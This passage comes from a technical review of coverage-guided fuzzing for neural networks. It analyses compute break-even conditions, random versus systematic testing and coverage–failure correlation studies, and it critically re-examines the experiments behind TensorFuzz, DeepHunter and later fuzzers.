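The benefit of guidance is also limited, because q can't exceed 1 and so q/p can't exceed 1/p. If blind mutation triggers failures 60% of the time, guidance with an overhead above 67% can't find more failures with the same compute. The MindSpore fuzzer runs 210 coverage passes for every 20 prediction passes, so it uses 11.5 times the compute of an unguided fuzzer if all passes take the same amount. With equal compute, it can't find more instances of any failure that blind mutation triggers more than about 8.7% of the time.

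One-off costs raise the bar further. If preparation takes F out of the budget B, the condition becomes

q/p > (1 + o) × B/(B − F)

DeepHunter uses 60,000 passes to run the MNIST training images through the network. This multiplies the advantage guidance needs to beat random search by 2.5 when the total budget is 100,000 passes, but by only 1.01 when it is six million.

Both p and q are averages over a whole run, and q may change as the corpus grows. The rule also counts failing inputs, so a fuzzer that finds the same fault a thousand times scores a thousand. Counting distinct failures would require accounting for how often a search finds the same fault again.

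### Random against systematic testing

Böhme and Paul (2015) provide such an account for software in general in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*. They divide a program's possible inputs into k groups. In each group, either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any. Random testing draws inputs uniformly, taking one unit of time for each, and may hit the same group many times. Their idealized systematic tester draws each input from a randomly chosen group it has not yet visited, taking c units of time per input.

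If all groups are the same size, the expected share of groups visited after n units of time is

random: 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

systematic: n/(ck)

Random testing finds errors quickly at first but slows down as it picks more groups it has already tested, while systematic testing finds them at a constant rate. With 1,000 groups, 15 of them faulty, and c = 2, systematic testing finds an average of 6 errors in the first 800 units of time, and random testing finds 8.2. Both reach 12 errors at 1,600 units. Systematic testing is ahead at 3,000 units, so which method does better depends on when the comparison stops.

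Böhme and Paul then ask how long an ideal tester may take per input. Suppose the aim is to visit groups that together hold a share x of all inputs. They show that random testing gets there sooner, on average, once c, the ideal tester's time per input as a multiple of a random test's, exceeds roughly 1/(ex − ex²), where e ≈ 2.718. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and x is 90%, the ideal tester has to stay below 41 milliseconds. In their simulations with x at 99%, the true break-even point never exceeded 7 times the duration of a random test, well below the formula's limit of about 37 times.

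The other aim they consider, finding the most errors in a fixed time, is closer to how people judge fuzzers. For groups of equal size, setting the two expected counts equal gives a break-even cost of

c₀ = n / (k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ))

With 1,000 groups and a budget of 100 units, c₀ is 1.05. The systematic tester can afford an overhead of only 5%, because random testing has hardly begun to repeat itself. This matters for fine coverage criteria. If each of the 268,000 sections in the 268-neuron digit classifier corresponded to a separate group of inputs, a short fuzzing run would gain almost nothing by avoiding repeats. (In fact one input lands in many sections at once, so the correspondence is loose.)

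Unequal group sizes can give systematic testing a large advantage. In one simulation, most groups held less than a millionth of the inputs each, and smaller groups were more likely to contain an error. Random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still match random testing.

The "bad!" program is an extreme case of unequal groups. Its inputs fall into five groups according to how many checks they pass, and the crashing group holds one input in 4.3 billion. The ideal tester would find the crash in three draws on average. The coverage-guided fuzzer takes 4,096 because it has no list of groups and has to work its way from one to the next.

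The argument about time per test also applies to neural networks, since any technique must be effective enough to make up for the time it adds to each test. The ideal tester does not carry over, because it requires a division of the inputs that matches the errors exactly, and no coverage criterion is known to provide one for a classifier. Böhme and Paul expect that realistic techniques can add less time per test than the ideal one before random testing becomes more efficient. Their random tester draws from the whole input space, whereas a fuzzer samples near its seeds.

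They propose a compromise in which the tester samples at random until the expected wait for the next new group exceeds the time a systematic test takes, then switches to systematic testing. If the groups are equal in size and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one (c = 2), the switch comes when random testing has visited half of the groups. A neural network fuzzer could try the same approach by mutating inputs at random while new kinds of failure appear quickly, and measuring coverage only once they become rare. It would need a way to recognise a new kind of failure.

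### When measuring distance costs more than testing

Adaptive random testing is an older attempt to improve on random search by avoiding repetition, and it looks much like TensorFuzz. Testers assume that failing inputs cluster, so that an input close to one that passed will probably pass too, and they therefore spread the tests out. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the two best-known versions. One draws a fixed number of random candidates, usually ten, and runs the candidate furthest from all earlier tests. The other, restricted random testing, draws candidates until one lies further than a set threshold from every earlier test.

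TensorFuzz's test for new coverage has the same form as the threshold version, but it differs in two ways. Restricted random testing measures distance between inputs, so it can reject a candidate before running the program. TensorFuzz measures distance between activations, which are available only after running the network, so rejecting a mutant saves no computation on that mutant. Restricted random testing also lowers its threshold as tests accumulate, while TensorFuzz keeps its threshold L fixed.

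Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, tested the method on 3,727 faulty versions of programs, using nearly ten trillion test cases. Earlier studies had mostly counted how many tests each method needed before the first failure, which leaves out the time spent calculating distances. When Arcuri and Briand included that time, adaptive random testing was highly inefficient even on trivial problems. On a standard triangle-classification problem, plain random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while the adaptive version took prohibitively long. When they ignored calculation time and used a small, fixed number of tests, the adaptive version was only slightly more likely to find a failure. They also criticised the earlier case studies for using programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

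The method requires a lot of computation because it compares each candidate with every earlier test. With ten candidates per test, 10,000 tests require about 500 million distance calculations. Huang and colleagues propose an approximate search that reduces this computation. In experiments on more than 30 real programs, their version detected failures about as well as the original method. TensorFuzz also uses approximate search to reduce computation.

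Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, objected that the trial used planted faults. His own group tests real software containing programmers' real mistakes, and he says he will disbelieve conclusions drawn from planted faults until he sees evidence to the contrary. The objection has some force against the failure rates, since planted faults may be easier or harder to hit than real ones. It has much less force against the finding on computing time, because the distance calculations take the same time whatever kind of fault the program contains.

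Testing a neural network on one input takes far more computation than classifying a triangle, which changes the balance. Suppose a network needs a million multiplications per input. Comparing ten logits with 1,000 stored points takes about 10,000 multiplications, an overhead of 1%. Comparing a layer of 1,000 neurons with 10,000 stored points takes ten million, an overhead of 1,000%. Both figures assume an exact search and ignore differences in how well the hardware handles each task. The same fuzzer's overhead can therefore be negligible or prohibitive, depending on the layer it tracks and the size of its corpus.

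Under the clustering assumption, the neighbours of a failing input probably fail too, so a fuzzer can find many failing inputs fastest by staying near the first one, but it has to move away to find a different failure. A fuzzer guided by a criterion that rewards novelty may therefore find fewer failing inputs but more distinct failures.

### Three searches that go by the name "random"

In papers that compare a fuzzer with "random" testing, "random" may mean drawing fresh random inputs, mutating an original seed once, or chaining mutations and choosing at random which mutants to keep. The "bad!" example, with one-byte mutations, shows how these three methods differ.

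| Search | Starts from real seeds | Changes accumulate | Coverage picks what to keep | Average tries to reach "bad!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random inputs | no | no | no | 4.3 billion |
| One mutation from an original seed | yes | no | no | never succeeds |
| Chained mutation, random retention | yes | yes | no | more than 4 billion |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | yes | yes | yes | 4,096 |

Random inputs generated from scratch are a poor baseline for testing an image classifier, because an image of random pixels has no correct label for the network to get wrong. A fuzzer that beats this baseline may do so only because it started from photographs. Böhme and Paul make the same point about ordinary software, arguing that if the systematic technique generates only valid inputs, the random one should too.

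A baseline that applies a single mutation to an original seed removes that advantage, but its changes still can't accumulate. A baseline that keeps mutants at random and mutates them again avoids both problems, so any difference in results must come from how the guided fuzzer chooses which mutants to keep, or from the computation it spends choosing.

The unguided run would match the guided run more closely if it kept a randomly chosen mutant each time the guided run kept one, rather than only matching the overall retention rate. A guided fuzzer typically keeps many mutants early on and few later, while a constant rate would spread them evenly, so the two corpora would grow differently. Both runs also need the same rule on whether failing inputs may enter the corpus, because otherwise only one of them could find more failures by mutating earlier ones.

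### What equal cost has to include

A careful comparison of guided and random fuzzing reports both running time and the number of passes through the network. Running time includes all the work, but it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. The number of passes is easier to compare across machines, but it leaves out work done outside the network. For example, TensorFuzz reads its activations from the same pass that gives the prediction, so a count of passes would show no overhead even though TensorFuzz also searches for the nearest neighbour. In the MindSpore fuzzer, most of the overhead is extra passes, so the count would include most of it.

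Gradient-based methods also need backward passes, which compute the derivatives, and each takes about as much compute as a forward pass or more. Ten gradient steps therefore take at least as much compute as testing 20 random mutants. The baseline should also get as many trial runs to tune the strength of its noise as the guided fuzzer gets to choose L and a layer.

When Odena and Goodfellow compared a network with its lower-precision copy, they gave random search the same number of mutations as TensorFuzz, which ignores the time TensorFuzz spends checking coverage. In their language model experiment, they ran each method for 24 hours, which includes all the time each method uses, but they ran each method only once.

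A single run of each fuzzer is weak evidence. Arcuri and Briand point out in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* that a randomised method's results vary between runs, even on the same problem. For the rare failure in the break-even table, the guided fuzzer has about a 49% chance of finding it at least once, and the unguided one about 1%. If each runs once, there is about a 51% chance that neither finds it and the guided fuzzer's large advantage goes unseen. Single runs can also show an advantage that doesn't exist. Two identical fuzzers that each find a failure in 30% of their runs will differ in 42% of single-run comparisons.

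Researchers on ordinary fuzzing know these problems well. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. Their own experiments showed that such problems can lead to wrong or misleading conclusions, and they offered guidelines for better evaluations. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers published at leading venues between 2018 and 2023, still reports a "surprising disregard" of the existing guidelines.

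Neural network fuzzing adds choices that make a fair comparison harder. Guided and random search must use the same oracle and the same mutations, including the same limits on how far an image may change. If one tool may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and the other by up to 10, the first will probably report more failures for that reason alone.

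## Correlation studies: does higher coverage go with more failures

Coverage guidance can find more failures only if inputs that raise coverage fail more often than other inputs, or if mutating them leads to failures more often. Researchers can test the first condition without running a fuzzer. They assemble many sets of test images, measure each set's coverage, and check whether sets with higher coverage contain more failures.

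### Early doubts

Li, Ma and colleagues published an early study of this question, using two datasets, in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They found no correlation between a test set's coverage and its number of misclassified images when the images were natural, meaning unaltered. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports their argument that the coverage criteria may be too fine for failures on natural images and too coarse for adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network err.

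Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test sets. They trained 25 image classifiers, then retrained each one three times with adversarial images added, for a total of 100 networks. For each network, they measured the coverage of the standard test images and estimated how far an image must change before its label changes. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with one such estimate, the CLEVER score. Networks that gained more coverage after retraining did not tend to gain more robustness.

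This is weak evidence about fuzzing. Dong and colleagues ran the same images through every network on a given dataset, so differences in coverage came from the networks, for example from how many neurons are usually active. GoogLeNet-family networks often showed the opposite correlations to other families. The retraining result concerns whether failures help to repair a network, not whether coverage helps to find them.

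### Why the size of the test set must stay constant

Adding inputs to a test set can raise its coverage but never lower it, and it usually adds failures too. If 10% of images fail, a set of 1,000 has about 100 failures and a set of 100 has about 10, and the larger set almost certainly has higher coverage. A study that mixed the two sizes would find a strong correlation even if coverage had nothing to do with failure.

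In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the experiments that had introduced several coverage criteria, including those in DeepGauge. These experiments measured the coverage of a set of natural images, added an equal number of adversarial images, and took the rise in coverage as a sign that the criteria detect adversarial images. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison using k-multisection coverage on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Coverage was 58.53% with 5,000 natural images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more natural images instead raised it to 64.50%.

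They then held test-set size constant. For each of nine pairs of dataset and network, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. They used Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings and also runs from −1 to 1. They used up to four ways of making adversarial inputs per network, which gave 29 cases. Sets of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

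Besides the older criteria, they tested two forms of surprise coverage. An input's surprise measures how much its activations differ from those of the training data. One form estimates how likely the activations are, given the training data, and the other measures distances to training examples. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many a test set reaches.

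| Criterion | Cases | Correlation of 0.4 or more | Correlation of −0.4 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 29 | 2 | 8 |
| k-multisection coverage | 29 | 1 | 7 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 29 | 13 | 0 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 25 | 5 | 5 |

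The five criteria that fuzzers such as DeepHunter use mostly had weak correlations with failures or none, and the correlations for k-multisection coverage were more often negative than positive. Likelihood-based surprise coverage correlated much better with failures, but its results depended on an upper limit on surprise that the tester has to guess. When Chen and colleagues lowered this limit to exclude the top tenth of values, one correlation on the CIFAR-10 classifier ResNet-20 went from 0.71 to −0.86.

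The cases closest to fuzzing involve two networks that predict steering from road images. Chen and colleagues altered the images as a fuzzer might, by blocking random parts or randomly changing the light. On one network, as the share of blocked images rose, strong neuron activation coverage tended to rise (correlation 0.81) and k-multisection coverage tended to fall (−0.99). Blocked images may push neurons above their normal range, which counts toward the first criterion but not the second. On the other network, coverage on all five older criteria tended to fall as the share of images with altered light rose. The same kind of mutation can therefore look productive or useless depending on the criterion and the network.

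Some of the positive correlations may come from the size of the change to an image. On ResNet-20, strong neuron activation coverage correlated at 0.72 with the share of images made by the fast gradient sign method, but at only 0.14 with the share made by the Carlini and Wagner attack. Both methods are designed to fool the network, but only the second is also designed to keep the change small.

### What remains with natural images

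Chen and colleagues also built test sets from natural inputs alone and compared each set's coverage with the share of its inputs that the network got wrong. Of 61 combinations of coverage criterion and network, 45 showed no significant correlation, 13 showed a weak positive one and 3 showed a negative one. No correlation reached 0.4.

Their explanation is that the networks made few errors, so the error rate hardly differed between test sets. This fits the digit classifier, which was 98.68% accurate and would get about 13 images wrong in a set of 1,000. It fits less well for the two networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because they misclassified roughly a third of their images and the highest correlation for either was still only 0.19. Even so, the random sets would have differed in error rate by only a few percentage points, so the test is better at ruling out a strong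 link than a weak one.

### Counting distinct failures by clustering

To avoid counting the same weakness many times, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, grouped similar failures and counted the groups, which they call faults. They used four image datasets and five network designs, in six pairings. Their method has four steps:

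1. Run the network on its training and test images and collect every image it gets wrong.
2. Describe each of these images by 512 features from VGG-16, a separate network trained on general photographs, and add the correct label and the wrong one.
3. Compress this description to fewer dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP.
4. Find dense groups with a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, and discard images that belong to no group.

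For one MNIST classifier, 1,215 wrongly classified test images and 8,055 training images formed 85 clusters. To check that a cluster represents a shared cause of errors, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two CIFAR-10 networks separately for each of the ten largest clusters, adding 85% of that cluster's images to the training data. On average, the first network classified 66.64% of the cluster's remaining images correctly, but only 27.74% of the images in other clusters. The second network scored 69% and 29.8%. The original networks had got all of these images wrong.

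This supports using the number of clusters as a rough count of distinct failures. The gains on other clusters suggest that the causes overlap, although retraining without any failing images might also have corrected some of those failures. The description also includes both labels, so a cluster may represent little more than a common confusion, such as 4s read as 9s.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared coverage with the number of clusters represented in each set. They also compared that number with measures of how varied the images were, which don't require running the network under test. They dropped one of the three original measures, based on file compression, because it didn't rise when they added more classes of image and took about an hour to compute for each set of 100.

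The most successful measure, geometric diversity, treats each image's VGG-16 features as a vector. With the vectors of a test set S as the rows of a matrix V, it is

G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

This is the squared volume of the shape the vectors span. Two vectors of length 1 give a value of 1 if they are at right angles, 0.25 if they are 30 degrees apart, and 0 if they are identical, so near-duplicates add almost nothing.

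| Measure | Positive, significant correlations with clusters, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

The coverage correlations were also unstable. For one MNIST network, the correlation between neuron boundary coverage and the number of clusters was −0.30 in sets of 100 images and 0.32 in sets of 200.

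Of the 210 tests of coverage criteria, 18 gave positive, significant correlations. Chance alone would produce about five, though the tests share image sets and so aren't independent. With only 60 sets per test, a coefficient has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so only about one test in five would detect a true correlation of 0.15. These results are therefore compatible with a weak link between coverage and distinct failures.

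Geometric diversity has an advantage in this comparison because it and the failure clusters both use VGG-16 features. A set that spreads widely across those features will tend to include images from more of the clusters defined by them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for a related problem by clustering all test images, including those classified correctly. Sets that included images from more of these clusters didn't contain more failure clusters. That is reassuring, but the comparison still relies on shared features.

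The results for geometric diversity are also surprisingly uniform. In four of the six pairings, all 20 coefficients lie between 0.25 and 0.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. With independent samples of 60 sets, the standard deviation would typically be about 0.12, so the 30 out of 30 result needs replication. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain misclassification rate. If the main result holds, diverse test sets find more varied failures but not more failures in total.

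### Ranking natural images

*Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 criteria on six datasets and nine networks, again with natural images. Its findings are more favourable to some criteria. Neuron boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and the two surprise measures could help rank images so that likely failures come first. All four could also pick out images unlike the training data, and the two boundary criteria did so with less computation than the surprise measures.

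This doesn't contradict the weak correlations that Chen and colleagues found. A ranking can use how unusual each image is, but the coverage of a whole set doesn't increase when a second image lands in a region already covered. The same limit applies to a coverage-guided fuzzer.

Wang and colleagues also found that criteria that consider neurons together measure a test set's diversity better than criteria that treat each neuron separately. Two path criteria, which follow a decision through neurons in several layers, correlated highly with diversity. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had found a significant positive correlation between coverage and geometric diversity in only 13 of 175 tests, but they hadn't included path criteria. The doubts raised in 2019 came from work on simpler criteria, so the later results narrow their scope. Wang and colleagues also found that settings have a large effect,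 especially how finely a criterion divides activations, so a poor result may be due to the settings as much as the criterion.

### Ranking test sets and steering a search

A coverage criterion can guide a search well even if it doesn't predict which finished test sets contain failures. The program that crashes on "bad!" is an extreme case. Random sets of 1,000 four-character strings would almost never contain a crash, so there would be no crashes for branch coverage to correlate with. Yet branch coverage leads a fuzzer to the crash within a few thousand tries. For ordinary software, Chen and colleagues cite Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), who found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and the effectiveness of Java test suites of equal size, yet coverage-guided fuzzers are widely used on ordinary code.

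Coverage can also correlate with failures when guidance doesn't help a fuzzer find them. Suppose heavily distorted images fail often and push many neurons out of their normal range. Test sets with more of these images would have higher boundary coverage and more failures. But once a coverage-guided fuzzer had reached all the boundary regions it could, it would discard further distorted images, including passing ones that might have led to new failures. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* also cites Harel-Canada and colleagues as finding that considering neuron coverage produced fewer test inputs.

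DeepHunter never keeps failing mutants in its queue, so it benefits little from a simple correlation between coverage and failure. Its guidance can help only if passing mutants that raise coverage have more failing descendants than passing mutants that don't. One could test this directly by mutating each passing mutant of both kinds the same number of times and comparing how often the results fail.

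## What the fuzzers' own authors found

Most of the fuzzers' developers tested them on networks without also running a similar unguided search, so their results don't show what guidance adds. The main exception is TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow compared with random search on three kinds of failure.

| Failure | TensorFuzz | Random search | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-number values in a flawed digit classifier | 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs | 100,000 samples per random run; TensorFuzz described only as quick |
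| Disagreement with a 16-bit copy | 70% of seed images | no new ones | same number of mutations |
| Blacklisted words from a language model | 6 of 10 words | 1 of 10 words | 24 hours and one run each |

### Numerical errors

For the first comparison, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe loss function (the formula that scores a network's errors during training). The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no MNIST image made it produce a not-a-number value (NaN). In every run, TensorFuzz started from random MNIST images and found an input that produced a NaN.

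The million random samples without a hit put an upper limit on how often this kind of random search triggers the error. If each sample has the same independent chance p of triggering it, the probability of no hits is (1 − p)^1,000,000. That probability is 5% when p is about 0.000003, so with 95% confidence the rate is below 1 in 330,000.

The samples probably weren't independent, since mutants of one image resemble each other and some images may lie much nearer to an error than others. In the worst case, each run counts as a single observation. Random search failed in all ten runs, which would then show only that its success rate for runs of this length is below 26%. By the same reasoning, TensorFuzz's success rate is above 74%, so luck doesn't explain the gap.

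A common cause of NaN values in a loss function is the logarithm of a probability that the computer has rounded down to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the score for one class falls more than about 100 below the highest score. Adding a little noise once is unlikely to push the scores that far apart, but adding it many times might, especially if the fuzzer keeps the mutants whose scores are unlike those it has already seen.

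Odena and Goodfellow describe TensorFuzz's random-search baseline only as 100,000 samples from the corpus, and don't say whether mutated inputs could join that corpus. If they couldn't, TensorFuzz may have outperformed the baseline only because its noise could accumulate over successive mutations.

Demir, Eniser and Sen (2020) report in *DeepSmartFuzzer* that TensorFuzz's original distance threshold was too small for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so any small mutation could raise coverage. If the threshold was also too small in the NaN experiment, TensorFuzz kept nearly every mutant, and coverage had little effect on which ones it kept. This is only a possibility, because the networks were different. A baseline that kept mutants at random would have shown whether coverage guidance helped.

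Odena and Goodfellow also consider whether gradients would find numerical errors faster, but say there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN. This is reasonable if the tester doesn't know what causes the error, but a tester who already suspects the logarithm of zero could use gradients to drive the scores apart.

### Disagreements with a 16-bit copy

The second experiment tested quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Odena and Goodfellow reduced the numbers in an ordinary digit classifier from 32 bits to 16, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. When TensorFuzz could change each pixel of a seed image by up to 0.4, it found disagreements for 70% of the images they tried. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes of that size could turn a black background mid-grey but should leave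 most digits readable.

These failures lie in a narrow band around the boundary between two classes, so a search has to move an image almost exactly onto that boundary. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.008 apart, so two versions with scores in that range will usually disagree only if the top two scores are nearly tied. Rounding errors in earlier layers can widen the band somewhat.

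Random search found no disagreements "that didn't already exist", which is an odd phrase because the networks had agreed on the whole test set. The plot of TensorFuzz's progress shows ten runs, so the 70% may mean seven of ten. If random search also had ten runs, a difference of seven to none would still be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Comparing the two methods at an equal number of mutations ignores the time TensorFuzz spends on coverage checks, but this probably matters little here. Random search failed in all ten runs, which puts its success rate below 26% per run. Even at 26%, it would need about four times as many mutations to reach 70%, and coverage checks on a small corpus are unlikely to take as long as those extra mutations.

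A more important limitation is that Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz only with random search. A fuzzer could instead keep the mutants that narrow the gap between the top two scores, which leads straight towards the band and requires no stored activations. The TensorFuzz result doesn't show that new activations are a better guide than that gap.

### Unwanted words

The language model in the third experiment writes one character at a time, and TensorFuzz measured coverage on the model's internal state after the model had read the opening text. TensorFuzz and random search both made the model repeat words too often, but TensorFuzz got it to produce six of the ten blacklisted words, while random search got it to produce one.

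The result counts different words, not repeats of the same word, and it fits the theory that guidance helps more with rare failures than with common ones. But each method was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. If the ten words were independent trials, two equally good methods would differ this much about 6% of the time. The words probably aren't independent, though, because an opening that leads to one may lead to others.

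The vague baseline is a bigger problem here. If the random search made one edit to a 20-character opening, with an alphabet of 65 characters, it had only about 2,700 possible edits to try. Odena and Goodfellow reset the model's random seed before every sample, so the same opening always gave the same continuation. A search limited to single edits could have run out of new results long before the 24 hours were over, while TensorFuzz could keep editing its earlier edits.

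### Mistakes in real code

The flawed loss function was planted, which invites Meyer's objection about adaptive random testing. The 2019 conference version of TensorFuzz partly answers it. Odena, Goodfellow and their two co-authors report using the tool to expose broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories and to improve TensorFlow's performance. Property-based testing suits the second use because a faster version of a routine should normally return the same results as the old one.

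These cases show that the tool can help with code that people use. The abstract presents them as applications, not comparisons with random search, so we can't tell from them whether a fuzzer without coverage guidance would have found the same mistakes.

### DeepHunter's failures and its coverage

Xie and colleagues argue that a fuzzer without coverage keeps seeds that add nothing, which bury the interesting seeds in its queue. Their 2018 experiments don't test this claim, because every run used a coverage criterion. The experiments were much larger than those for TensorFuzz, with seven networks: three digit classifiers (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5), two CIFAR-10 classifiers (ResNet-20 and VGG-16), and two ImageNet classifiers (MobileNet and ResNet-50). They fuzzed each network for 24 hours with each of six criteria, starting from 500 or 1,000 correctly classified images.

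Bottom-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k least active in their layer for at least one input. The table shows the total number of failing images the runs produced.

| Criterion guiding the run | Average coverage, before and after | Failing images, three digit classifiers | Failing images, four larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% → 33.9% | 14,500 | 5,000 |
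| k-multisection coverage | 28.8% → 75.8% | 2,400 | 32,200 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.4% → 10.8% | 12,700 | 36,300 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.2% → 12.3% | 14,600 | 34,800 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 41.4% → 45.6% | 10,300 | 39,200 |
| Bottom-k neuron coverage | 28.2% → 32.2% | 16,300 | 37,900 |

Xie and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in coverage and count it as a success. But adding inputs can't lower coverage, so unguided mutation would probably have raised it too, by an unknown amount.

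The failure counts are more informative. Neuron coverage led to six times as many failing images as k-multisection coverage on the digit classifiers, but less than a sixth as many on the larger networks. Coverage rose by far the most under k-multisection, which produced the second-lowest total of failures. Percentages under different criteria aren't directly comparable, but a tester couldn't have chosen the best criterion by looking for the biggest rise.

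Two of the runs were accidentally close to unguided. In one of them, on ResNet-20, the neuron coverage fuzzer stopped finding new coverage after 24 batches. From then on it could only make single changes to the batches it already had, and it ended with no failures, while runs using the other five criteria found between 6,100 and 7,900 each. Xie and colleagues explain that one limited transformation was rarely enough to fool this network. The result shows the benefit of letting changes accumulate, which a fuzzer can also do by keeping mutants at random.

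The result on LeNet-1 was the opposite. Bottom-k coverage was 49.8% both before and after the run, so the criterion can have accepted few mutants, if any, and gave the fuzzer almost no guidance. Yet this run found 8,600 failing images, more than the run with any other criterion on that network. The k-multisection run raised coverage from 31.4% to 92.2% but found 1,100. Tracking coverage in finer detail may have slowed it down, or its queue may have filled with mutants that had little room left to change.

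Xie and colleagues call these failing images unique, but different images can expose the same failure. LeNet-1's 8,600 came from 1,000 seeds, an average of more than eight per seed. They also seem to have run the fuzzer only once for each network and criterion, so small differences in the table may be noise.

### Testing weaker and smaller versions of a network

Xie and colleagues also examined whether the generated images could be used to tell a good network from a worse one. They saved each of the five smaller networks at three stages of training, fuzzed the final version, and tested the two earlier versions on the images that the final version classified correctly. The earlier versions of LeNet-5 were 98.3% and 98.9% accurate on the standard test set, but 88.4% and 96.9% accurate on images from the boundary coverage run, a much wider gap.

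The versions therefore differ more on altered images than on ordinary test images. This may have nothing to do with coverage, since longer training could make a network more tolerant of blur and rotation. Testing the versions on images from an unguided run would show whether guidance widens the gap further.

After the fuzzing runs, Xie and colleagues also quantized the networks, reducing 1%, 50% or all of each network's weights from 32 bits to 16. They then reused the generated images to look for changed answers. The original seeds had revealed none. For fully quantized MobileNet, the images from each of the six runs revealed between 435 and 1,113 changed answers, and the top-k coverage run revealed the most.

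For ResNet-50, the number was between 6 and 22 when 1% of the weights were quantized, and between about 11,800 and 58,800 when half were. This suggests that quantizing half the weights damaged the network so badly that almost any large set of altered images might have exposed the problem. The counts also come without the number of images tested. A criterion that keeps more images provides more chances to find a change, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate.

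### DeepHunter against TensorFuzz

In 2019, Xie and colleagues presented a revised DeepHunter at ISSTA, a software testing conference. They report that it clearly outperforms TensorFuzz and DeepTest in coverage and in the number and diversity of defects found. Using criteria that reward activations outside the normal range, it found four times as many quantization defects as TensorFuzz on MobileNet.

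The fourfold difference is between two guided fuzzers, so it can't show that guidance beats random search. It may not even show that one kind of guidance beats another, because the published tools also differ in how they mutate inputs and choose seeds, and either difference could explain the result.

In their experiment on seed strategies, Xie and colleagues found that choosing diverse seeds mattered more than choosing recent ones, both for raising coverage and for detecting defects. DeepHunter's rule for choosing diverse seeds doesn't use coverage, so an unguided fuzzer could adopt it and would probably be a stronger baseline.

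They also report that 98% of mutated images kept their original meaning. The share could be lower among the images that caused failures. For example, if 5% of the images that kept their meaning and all of those that lost it cause failures, about 29% of the failures come from images that lost their meaning.

### Later fuzzers and their baselines

Papers on three later tools claim improvements over these fuzzers. DeepSmartFuzzer uses tree search to choose its mutations. CAGFuzz (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) alters images with a generative network. *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed NSGen, which describes a network's most influential neurons in words and keeps a mutant if its description differs enough from that of its seed.

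| Tool | Baselines | Budget | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSmartFuzzer | TensorFuzz; a reimplementation of DeepHunter | about 1,000 coverage-raising inputs; 2 hours, in some cases up to 24; 3 runs | rise in coverage |
| CAGFuzz | fast gradient sign method; DeepXplore; DeepHunter's eight transformations | 2,000 altered images per method and dataset | neuron coverage; failing images |
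| NSGen | 12 coverage criteria | 10,000 iterations or 6 hours; 5 runs | failing images; time per failure; classes covered |

Demir and colleagues measured only coverage. On LeNet-5, with TensorFuzz's distance criterion, DeepSmartFuzzer added about 76 new states, compared with 19 for DeepHunter and one for TensorFuzz. Their experiment can't show whether DeepSmartFuzzer also finds more failures, and if new states have little to do with failures, finding more of them doesn't make it better at testing.

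The experiment isn't quite fair even as a comparison of coverage. Demir and colleagues extended the time limit for promising runs, but not for TensorFuzz, because it adds inputs one at a time and might have needed days. Their significance test also pools 60 runs per tool across all criteria, although gains are counts under TensorFuzz's criterion and percentages under the others. Unless they rescaled the figures first, the large counts will have dominated the result.

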